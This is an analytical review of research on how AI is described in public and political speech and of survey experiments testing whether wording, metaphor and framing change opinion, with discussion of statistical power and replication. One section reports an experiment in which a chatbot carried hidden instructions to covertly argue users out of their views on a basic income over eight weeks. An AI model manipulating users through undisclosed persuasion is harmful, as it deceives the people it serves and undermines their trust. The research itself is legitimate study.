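Besides comparing AI to brains and machines, the public described it as something mythical (10.8%), often with the *Terminator* in mind, or as something fake (8.2%). Politicians spoke of journeys, races and war. Industry speakers used the race frame more than any other, but hardly anyone in the public sample used it, which is evidence that the frame has not spread to them.

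The comparison has a problem, though, because members of the public were explaining what AI is, while ministers were mostly discussing what to do about it. A minister who tells Parliament that Britain is on a path to safe AI might well tell a friend that AI is a sort of electronic brain. A voter who never mentions a race when describing AI might mention one if asked whether Britain should slow its development. Asking both groups the same question would have been fairer.

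Some of the coding is doubtful too. *UK Compass* counts "a tool that has been fed lots and lots of information" as describing an animal, but people also use "feed" for machines, as in feeding coins into a parking meter. It treats the power frame as a sign that the public worries about who controls AI, yet its example, "It is like having a digital assistant, or junior helper", could come from an advertisement. Other answers in the survey do show that worry, since 68% thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations. The report gives no figure for agreement between coders on the frames. The elite collection contains only 465 coded instances, so the 6% for races amounts to about 28. The gap between 2.3% and 19% for journeys would remain even with a fair amount of miscoding, but smaller gaps might not.

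A third study suggests that even the people who build AI have no single way of describing it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a computer to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024. They also interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They describe three ongoing disputes. The first, about method, is whether AI is something experts design from the top down or something whose abilities emerge from scale. The second is whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind. The third is how to use it, especially whether to speed up or slow down its development.

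This counts against the idea that the industry has one message. But the interviews can't show what the general public thinks, and Anthis and colleagues set out to build a theory rather than test who influenced whom.

### What people mean by "AI" in a poll

Polls seem to be a quicker way to track public opinion, but their results may differ because they ask different questions. In a 2025 Ipsos poll, 42% of Americans said AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and 41% said the reverse. In a Pew survey that year, 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. The wording explains some of the difference, because Ipsos asked about "products and services" and Pew asked about feelings.

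Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI*, asked 500 American adults the Ipsos question and then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Overall, 50% agreed that the benefits were greater and 20% disagreed. Among people who had considered only AI's effects on individuals, such as help with finding information, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, including jobs, privacy and who profits, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

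A poll can therefore move without anyone changing their opinion of chatbots or of AI's effect on society. If s is the share of people who consider society, the overall result is

agree = 62(1 − s) + 31s = 62 − 31s

disagree = 10(1 − s) + 39s = 10 + 29s

With s at 0.36, this gives about 51% to 20%, close to the actual result. If a month of news about layoffs raised s to 0.6, the result would be about 43% to 27%. A newspaper would report that support for AI had fallen, even though people had only started thinking about a different part of the subject. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people who start thinking about society answer like those who already do.

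Second Raven goes too far in saying that what people had in mind determined the outcome "entirely". Nobody assigned them to think about society or themselves, so people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to think of its social effects. The interviewer also asked people for their reasons after they had answered, so some may have invented reasons to fit their answers. Still, anyone who wants to know whether a company's words have spread should ask an open question first. If pollsters ask whether America must win the AI race, many people will agree, including some who had never thought of AI as a race until they read the question.

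### Has the public adopted company language?

Company language mostly hasn't spread to the public, at least on the evidence available up to the end of 2025. The companies' policy language, especially talk of an AI race, is common in official speech but rare when people describe AI themselves. There is better evidence that their product language has spread, because many people call AI an assistant. But using a product is probably enough to teach someone what it is called, just as people say "search engine" without adopting a theory of what the internet is for. Companies have a clearer influence on which stories newspapers cover, and they may influence officials directly, which would matter even if voters never repeated their phrases.

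None of these studies can establish cause, because none tracks a phrase from a company's announcement and compares the speech of people who encountered it with that of similar people who did not. A researcher could do this with a new phrase by asking both groups the same open question before and after the announcement. She would also need to check for influence in the other direction. *UK Compass* advises campaigners and politicians to start using the public's own metaphors. If they do, politicians and voters will sound more alike because the politicians have copied the voters.

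## How to test whether wording changes opinion

A phrase can spread widely without persuading anyone. People who talk about an AI race may have held the same views on regulation before they picked up the phrase, so counting how often they use it can't show whether it changed their views. A survey experiment can show this, at least for one text and one question, because the researcher decides who reads which words.

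### Designing the experiment

Suppose a researcher suspects that the race metaphor makes people less willing to require safety tests before a company releases a new AI model. She writes two versions of a short article that differ only in their opening. One begins "The United States and China are in a race to develop AI", and the other begins "The United States and China are both developing AI". Each participant reads one version, chosen at random, and rates their support for compulsory testing from 1 to 10. She then compares the two groups' average ratings.

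Random assignment lets a researcher attribute a difference in opinion to the wording. If she instead compared readers of a newspaper that uses the metaphor with readers of one that doesn't, the groups would already differ in politics, age and many other ways. Random assignment evens out such differences in large groups, but small groups can still be unbalanced. In one of the crime experiments described below, a group of 40 had 30 women and 10 men.

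The texts shown to each group should differ only in the frame. If the text that calls AI development a race also mentioned a powerful new Chinese model, readers might respond to that news rather than to the metaphor. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of experiments on welfare and similar topics, cites a study as an example of a large effect. In that study, 70% of respondents changed their opinion of a universal basic income after learning how it would affect their household's income and poverty levels, so it is better evidence about the effect of information than about the effect of wording.

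The group that reads the plain version is the control group. Without one, a researcher who compares two frames can miss an effect they share. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, some participants read a text that stressed free speech and others read one that stressed government regulation. Both groups rated hateful posts slightly less offensive than the control group, which read a neutral text, by about 0.03 scale points. Researchers comparing only the two frames would have seen almost no difference.

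She should also write down, before she sees any data, which question is the main one, how she will score the answers and whom she will exclude. Otherwise she may try several reasonable analyses and, without meaning to cheat, report the one that showed an effect. If she asks 20 independent questions and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even if the frame does nothing. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the hate speech study, only one of the effects on what people wanted done about the posts remained statistically significant after an adjustment for multiple testing.

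To check for narrowing as well, she could first ask people to list what the government might do about AI.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy concern crime in a fictional city called Addison. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report full of crime statistics. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood. The others read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police or harsher sentences) and reform (such as better schools or a stronger economy). Enforcement made up 74% of the answers in the beast group and 56% in the virus group.

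Changing a single word, so that crime was either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city, still produced a gap of 71% to 54%. The gap vanished when people instead thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor. The metaphor's position also mattered. When it opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose police or prisons as the issue to investigate further. When it came in the last sentence, there was no reliable difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how people interpret everything after it. Only 3% to 15% of participants, depending on the experiment, named the metaphor as an influence on their answer.

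When people in these experiments wrote their own suggestions after the one-word version, 62% favoured enforcement. When others saw a list that included education and the economy, only about 30% chose police or prisons. The comparison is rough because one question asked for a solution and the other for a topic to investigate. But it hints at how debate might narrow, since a list may well remind people of options they had forgotten.

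*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports further experiments in which 939 people chose the best policy from a list. The gap was smaller, with 42% of the beast group and 31% of the virus group choosing enforcement.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) followed up this work with four experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*. They noted that the report contained other metaphors, such as "defense systems have weakened", which fit both a beast and a virus and might reinforce the first sentence. They therefore wrote versions without these metaphors, and added a control version that described crime only as "a problem". In the first two experiments, they also asked people about policies before they read the report. They ran one experiment in Dutch in the Netherlands, replacing Addison with the real city of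 Almere.

None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three each had about 250 participants, split across six versions of the text, and Steen and colleagues calculated that each had only a 27% or 28% chance of detecting a small effect. For the fourth, they analysed answers from 1,026 people. They scored each person from 0 (top two choices both reform) to 2 (both enforcement), and the averages were 1.05 for the "beast" version, 1.09 for the "virus" version and 1.10 for the "problem" version.

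People leaned more towards enforcement after reading the report, whichever version they read. In the American experiment that measured this, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Some of the rise may come from the change in question, because people first chose policies for the country's top ten cities and then for Addison, where crime was soaring.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), focused on neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, one of the five policies on the list. Both teams had counted this policy as enforcement because 35 people had earlier given it an average rating of 58.7 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 242 people in 2014, the average was 36.7, while the ratings of the other four policies had hardly changed. They suggested that the economic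 crisis and later news about race and policing might have changed how people saw such programmes.

They then combined data from the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues with data from a new experiment of their own, for a total of 876 people, and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. Classified this way, 34.0% of people who read the beast metaphor chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor, as the theory predicts. Under the old classification of the same answers, the virus metaphor appeared to make people *more* inclined towards enforcement.

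Thibodeau and Boroditsky are right that an outdated classification can hide an effect. Their best evidence doesn't depend on how the policies are classified. Of the people who read the virus metaphor, 31.6% chose neighbourhood watch, compared with 20.3% of those who read the beast metaphor, and the difference remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five policies. This shows that the metaphors led people to different choices. It confirms the theory only if neighbourhood watch fits the virus metaphor, and Thibodeau and Boroditsky appear to have reclassified it that way after noticing a pattern in the published data. Researchers should make that kind of decision in advance.

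The gap between 34.0% and 29.6% is also weak evidence because its standard error is about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only in a model that accounted for age, sex, politics and other factors, and an algorithm chose that model from many candidates. Going by the model's coefficients, the effect seems to apply to women and to be almost zero for men.

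A better test left out the disputed policy and asked 521 people to choose between street patrols and education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read crime described as a beast and 53.4% of those who read it described as a virus. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report a significant result because 54.4% of all choices matched the metaphor, more than the 50% expected by chance. But the 7.6-point gap between the two groups has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so the result is suggestive at best.

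It remains plausible but unproven that changing a single word has a small effect on opinion. Steen and colleagues showed that the effect isn't reliable, and the reply showed that they failed to find it partly because of how they scored one answer. The 2011 claim that the metaphors divided people more than party politics did hasn't held up. In the two-option test, Republicans and Democrats differed by about 22 points, nearly three times the difference between readers of the two metaphors.

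Thibodeau and Boroditsky reply that they were testing the minimum effect of a metaphor, and that speakers outside the laboratory repeat and extend their metaphors. This is reasonable, but *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015) found only limited support for the idea that extending a metaphor makes it more persuasive. Its two experiments, with 354 and 361 people, extended the beast or virus metaphor through progressively more of the text.

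The two teams also disagreed about the control version. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people rated the severity of "crime is a problem" at 58 out of 100, compared with about 80 for the beast and 78 for the virus. They argued that the control was just a different text, not a neutral one. No wording is perfectly neutral, so researchers can't use a control group to learn what people would think if they had read no particular words. For many purposes that doesn't matter. An editor deciding whether to replace "race" with "development" only needs to compare how readers respond to each word.

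### How large framing effects are

To combine experiments that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. On a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations is one point.

Brugman and colleagues pooled 91 experiments on political metaphors and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, or 0.22 points on that scale. Metaphorical ideas had an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations and metaphorical words only 0.04, which is less than a tenth of a point. Part of the difference may arise because a text built around a metaphorical idea usually differs from its control in more than a few words. Effects were larger on beliefs, such as who is to blame for a problem, than on attitudes, and there was no reliable effect on what people intended to do.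 These figures may be somewhat too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that weak results go unpublished.

Framing in general seems to have larger effects than metaphor alone. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Brugman and colleagues, who compared metaphors with non-metaphorical texts, because many framing experiments compare two opposing frames. If one text raises support by 0.2 points and its rival lowers it by 0.2, the gap between them is 0.4, though each changed support by only 0.2. Emphasis frames also often introduce new information.

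Results also vary widely around the average. About 30% of the studies in *Framing social policy preferences* found clear effects, 9% found none, and most found an effect for some frames, groups or questions but not for others. In one study with a clear but modest effect, opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 38.3% to 33.4% after people read about the need for pension reform. Showing that a phrase such as "AI race" changes opinion therefore requires an experiment on that phrase, because existing results vary too much to predict its effect.

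### Competing frames and the passage of time

In a typical experiment, people read one text and answer questions a minute later. In everyday life, they also hear the other side, forget what they read, and hear the same phrase again. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in the more realistic studies that exposed people to competing frames, and concluded that citizens are more competent than some scholars suppose.

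Lecheler and de Vreese, in *What a Difference a Day Makes?*, tested repeated and competing frames over time with 1,324 people. Repeating a frame did not consistently strengthen its effect, though it could if the second exposure came soon after the first. When people met competing frames, the latest had the most influence. In the crime experiments, the metaphor had to come first to have any effect, but there it was part of a single paragraph and could affect how people read the sentences that followed. Lecheler and de Vreese tested separate messages read at different times, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

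*How long do news framing effects last?* (2016) reviewed studies that questioned people more than once, most of which found effects that outlasted the first exposure. How long the effects lasted depended heavily on whether people also encountered competing frames. The review found little research on how long effects on behaviour or emotion last.

Political loyalties can also limit the effect of framing. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to the frames by relying on their existing party attachments, whichever side the frames favored. Company language might therefore have the most influence on questions about AI before parties take sides on them.

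The findings on competition are reassuring only if people hear competing frames, and critics of AI companies argue that the alternatives have dropped out of debate. If the critics are right, an experiment that shows people one frame may be closer to real life than one that shows them two. Even so, the experiment would last only a few minutes, while the companies' vocabulary has been in circulation for years.

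### Sample size and null results

Suppose the researcher with the race article recruits 800 people, 400 for each version, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

√(2²/400 + 2²/400) ≈ 0.14

By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant here if it is at least about 0.28 points, or twice its standard error. But if the true effect were exactly 0.28 points, her estimate would fall below that threshold half the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, she needs one of about 0.4 points, or 2.8 standard errors, and she will often miss smaller ones.

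| True effect on the ten-point scale | Chance of detecting it with 400 per group | People per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (average for metaphorical ideas) | 87% | 320 |
| 0.40 | 81% | 390 |
| 0.22 (average for all political metaphors) | 34% | 1,300 |
| 0.08 (average for metaphorical words) | 9% | 9,800 |

Small experiments also overestimate the effects they detect. If the true effect is 0.22 points, her result can be significant only if she observes 0.28 or more, so every significant result will be too high. This is one reason striking findings tend to shrink when others repeat the experiments. It may help explain why the gap between beast and virus fell from 18 points in 2011 to less than 8 in 2015, although the questions also changed.

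If she finds no significant difference, she can't conclude that the metaphor has no effect. Suppose support for testing is 0.1 points lower in the race group. The margin of error is 0.28, so the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 0.38 to a rise of 0.18. To argue that the effect is negligible, she has to decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then show that her data rule out an effect of that size. The fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues comes much closer to this than their first three. On its scale from 0 to 2, beast readers scored 0.04 lower than virus readers, with a margin of error of about 0.11, so the beast metaphor is unlikely to have raised support for enforcement by more than about 0.07. This conclusion holds only if neighbourhood watch counts as enforcement.

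An average can also hide reactions that cancel out. In *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, people who read no frame rated the importance of climate policy at 7.14 on a scale from 0 to 10, and none of six framed messages raised the rating significantly. The researchers suggested that different groups might have reacted differently. Something similar may have happened in the 2013 experiments on crime, where the beast metaphor made Democrats and Independents 12 or 13 points more likely to choose enforcement and Republicans 3 points less likely, though the Republican figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 155 people. Researchers should name the groups they intend to compare in advance, since anyone who checks enough groups will find one whose opinion appears to have changed.

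Finally, participants may have seen the frame many times before the experiment. Someone who has heard for years that America is in an AI race probably won't change their mind after reading it once more, and may think of a race even when reading the plain version. The two groups would then give similar answers, even if the metaphor had already strongly influenced both. A researcher could partly avoid this by testing a phrase that companies have just introduced.

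## What experiments on AI framing have found

Since 2020, researchers have run experiments on the framing of AI with more than 35,000 people. Most compared texts that made different arguments or reported different facts, and only a few changed the vocabulary alone. Testing criticism of a word, such as "reasoning", requires a different experiment from testing criticism of talk about a whole subject, such as extinction.

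### Benefits against dangers

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 1,936 American adults, run in March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a sentence saying that AI can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read one saying that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both sentences, and a control group read only the definition. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (least favourable to AI) to 4.

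Average support was 2.50 in the control group, 2.59 among people who saw the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who saw the alarming one and 2.55 among those who saw both. The 0.18-point gap between the hopeful and alarming groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. Pictures had no clear effect by themselves but did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the alarming sentence with menacing machines from films, including a robot from *The Terminator*. The control text was not neutral, since its definition mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves".

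An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 tested a stronger form of framing than a single sentence. In May 2024, researchers gave some of a sample of 3,165 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words. One version promised better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same topics and warned, for instance, that pupils might no longer learn to write. On a scale from 1 to 7, the positive article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.40 points, and the negative one lowered them by 0.80. The positive article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the negative one lowered it by 0.67. The negative article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the positive article didn't reduce it.

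The comparisons with the control group are flawed because the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The control group finished with 1,330 people and the two article groups with 829 and 877, so hasty people probably stayed in the control group but were cut from the other two. If hasty people think differently about AI, that accounts for part of each effect. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the rule applied to both groups, whose support for development differed by 0.91 points.

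Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested framing on a narrower subject, AI's effect on energy use, with 2,142 Americans. In a positive paragraph, they said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and cleaner power. In a negative paragraph, they said that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

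| Opinion | Positive paragraph | Negative paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies should face stricter environmental rules | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Government should subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

According to the abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point fall wasn't significant at the usual 5% level. Even the 5.4-point rise is significant only because Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. They had registered that prediction in advance, so the choice is legitimate, but the result would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test. The effect on subsidies was much larger, probably because the positive paragraph described the technology the subsidy would pay for. It made little difference whether the paragraph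 cited a scientist or a news outlet.

The same positive paragraph about buildings raised people's willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by about 8 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people treat very different technologies as one thing because all of them are labelled "AI". Luccioni and LaCroix make the same complaint about the term, and this result is some of the better evidence for it.

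### Extinction against present harms

Mulgan, Lennard and others argue that warnings about human extinction distract from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They tested it on 10,800 people in three experiments: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

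Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, and a third about its benefits. Each participant in these groups read five headlines with their opening lines, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

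The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
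| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of these six numbers is negative. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three studies, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, only the rise of 0.18 in the first study was clearly significant, and it goes against the hypothesis because people who read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing present harms.

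The fall of 0.42 still deserves attention because its adjusted P value, 0.051, only just missed the 5% threshold. The third study was partly an attempt to repeat the result with more people, but this time the rating rose by 0.11 points. The margin of error, calculated from the published P value, is roughly 0.3 points either way. That rules out a fall as large as 0.42 among the people tested, but not one of 0.1 or 0.2. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. One possible reason is that the second study included Britons. Another is that its participants rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while those in the third rated all of them.

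Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion seems right for individual readers. But someone using a rating scale can give both extinction and facial recognition a 9, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing this month has to choose between them. Asking people to divide 100 points of concern, or a fixed budget, between the two dangers would be a harder test. Hoes and Gilardi did collect some rankings, but in their article they judge the hypothesis by the ratings.

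Mulgan's complaint is mostly about what journalists cover and what politicians do, which no experiment on readers can settle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* takes a similar view. It treats the result as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but leaves open whether such talk affects institutions' agendas, research funding or regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

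### The same content in different words

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of vocabulary's effects in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans seven- or eight-page packets of articles explaining either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest what to watch or buy. Each packet had an anthropomorphic version and a plainer one with the same content. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". They analysed answers from 815 people who passed a reading test.

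Before and after reading, people answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues then compared how much each group's opinions had changed.

Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means that the data are ten times as likely if the wording does nothing as if it has an effect of the kind the researchers assumed. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this can provide evidence *for* the absence of an effect. When the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 outcomes. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human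 teachers, although for language models alone there was weak evidence that wording affected that answer.

One of these outcomes bears on the suspicion, raised about the word "hallucination", that human-sounding language lets companies escape blame. In the plainer packet on recommendation systems, companies "use them to strongly influence" what people buy, while in the anthropomorphic packet the systems themselves influence people. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for mishaps, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The wording made no apparent difference to how much they blamed the developer.

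Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a packet of articles on catastrophic risks from AI, to check that opinions could change in one sitting. These people came to see AI's effect on society as much worse, with a Bayes factor above 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but this result is less certain because the questions before and after the reading were different and everyone got them in the same order. The second set may have produced more negative answers whatever people had read. Comparisons between the anthropomorphic and plain versions don't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions. Even this packet didn't clearly change most of the other opinions measured, including whether humans might lose control of AI.

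Participants also described a picture of a person talking to a chatbot, once before reading and once after. Company language could spread if anthropomorphic articles taught people to write anthropomorphically, but Hou and colleagues found little sign of this. People who read about catastrophe did use more anthropomorphic language afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this increase strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, a size they elsewhere describe as weak, so either the label or the number is wrong.

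Two other studies have tested terms for AI. *Appendix C*, the supplement to an earlier American survey, reports that it made no difference whether a question about careful management referred to "AI", "robots" or both. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports a German experiment from August 2025, in which 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that had given patients better answers than doctors did. Some versions stressed progress and others risk. Some described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, some as precise and objective, and some as neither. People trusted AI more after reading about progress, and describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust further.

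This is a problem for critics who think human-like words inflate people's trust, because here the machine-like words did so. But the experiment didn't test vocabulary alone, since "empathetic" and "precise" credit the chatbot with different qualities. In a second experiment, 868 people talked to either Kai, a chatbot with a human picture and a friendly manner, or InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip. The human-like design made people feel more connected to the chatbot, and feeling more connected was associated with better ratings in other respects. Silva Luna and colleagues call the effects modest. Their participants may also not have been very attentive. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three-quarters of the sample, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the data.

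Hou and colleagues point out that small effects of anthropomorphic language could build up over years or matter across a large population, and they don't claim that such language is harmless. They measured general opinions, not whether a word like "reasoning" leads people to trust a particular answer. Testing that would require an experiment in which people see an AI system's answers under different labels and decide whether to rely on them.

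### Statements about jobs

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest single experiment, conducted in October and early November 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so they read it far more closely than most people listen to a speech.

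Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and wrote two arguments for their answer. A language model sorted the arguments by type. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted intervention.

| Change in percentage points | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |

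The optimistic statement also made people 8.3 points more likely to give a pro-market argument. So the statements affected the reasons people gave more than their answers. People mostly moved away from their earlier views. The pessimistic statement increased mentions of job losses mainly among those who had been optimistic, which doesn't fit the idea that frames only harden existing opinions.

Battiston and colleagues then asked people whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three statements. In the control group, 45% were willing. The optimistic statement reduced this by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect, so the article's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, goes further than the results. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition, and the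 researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements people had read.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again. The groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or in their support for any specific policy. A lot had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government, but those events affected all the groups.

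Predictions about timing seem to matter even less. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave 2,440 American adults forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs, but didn't meaningfully change their support for retraining workers or for a universal basic income. This is evidence against one version of the critics' argument, that executives win over the public simply by announcing that powerful AI is close. The experiment didn't test whether such announcements affect investors or ministers, who have more reason to act on a forecast.

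### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Nearly all these studies measured opinion within minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared that approach with persuasion spread over weeks of ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks, from August to late September 2026. One version had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of these users had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

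Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the covert message had had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned a basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% still never encountered the message. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Limited exposure doesn't fully explain the result, however, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more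 than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

Some of the gap may be due to timing. People in the open conversation group answered the questions straight afterwards, but most of the covert group had last heard about a basic income days or weeks before, if at all. Among the 24% of participants who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's choice of topics determined who was in that group.

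The experiment tested arguments about economic policy, not the vocabulary of AI. It is also a poor model of a phrase like "AI race", which a regular newspaper reader may see several times a week, because users with the covert chatbot encountered its subject only two or three times in two months, on average. They also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it, a risk that a company does not run by calling its product an assistant. The experiment does show how much an effect can shrink between a survey and daily life, even in the same sample and on the same question. If a study finds that a text about AI moved opinion, that effect could shrink similarly in daily life.

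### Arguments matter more than vocabulary

The studies used different scales, but readers can compare their effects by dividing each one by the length of its scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a change of one point is 25% of the scale's length.

| What people read or heard | Policy opinion | Change from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| One alarming sentence (Bingaman and colleagues) | Support for AI | −2.3%, not significant |
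| A paragraph on AI's energy use (Brodeur and colleagues) | Support for regulating AI companies | +2.7% |
| A 400-word negative article (*Science Communication*) | Support for federal regulation | +3.5% |
| A pessimistic political statement (Battiston and colleagues) | Wants politicians to intervene | +6.7% |
| Eight weeks of covert arguments (Velez and colleagues) | Basic income | 1.3% |
| One open conversation (Velez and colleagues) | Basic income | 12.3% |

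The comparison is rough, particularly for the political statement, where people could only answer yes or no. Still, a short persuasive text usually shifts opinions on policy by a few per cent of the scale, and it shifts beliefs about the technology considerably more. The negative article in *Science Communication* lowered expectations of AI by 13% of the scale, and the paragraph on energy use lowered expectations of its environmental effect by 15%. Both effects are about four or five times as large as the same texts' effects on support for regulation. People can easily accept that AI uses a great deal of electricity without changing their minds about what the government should do.

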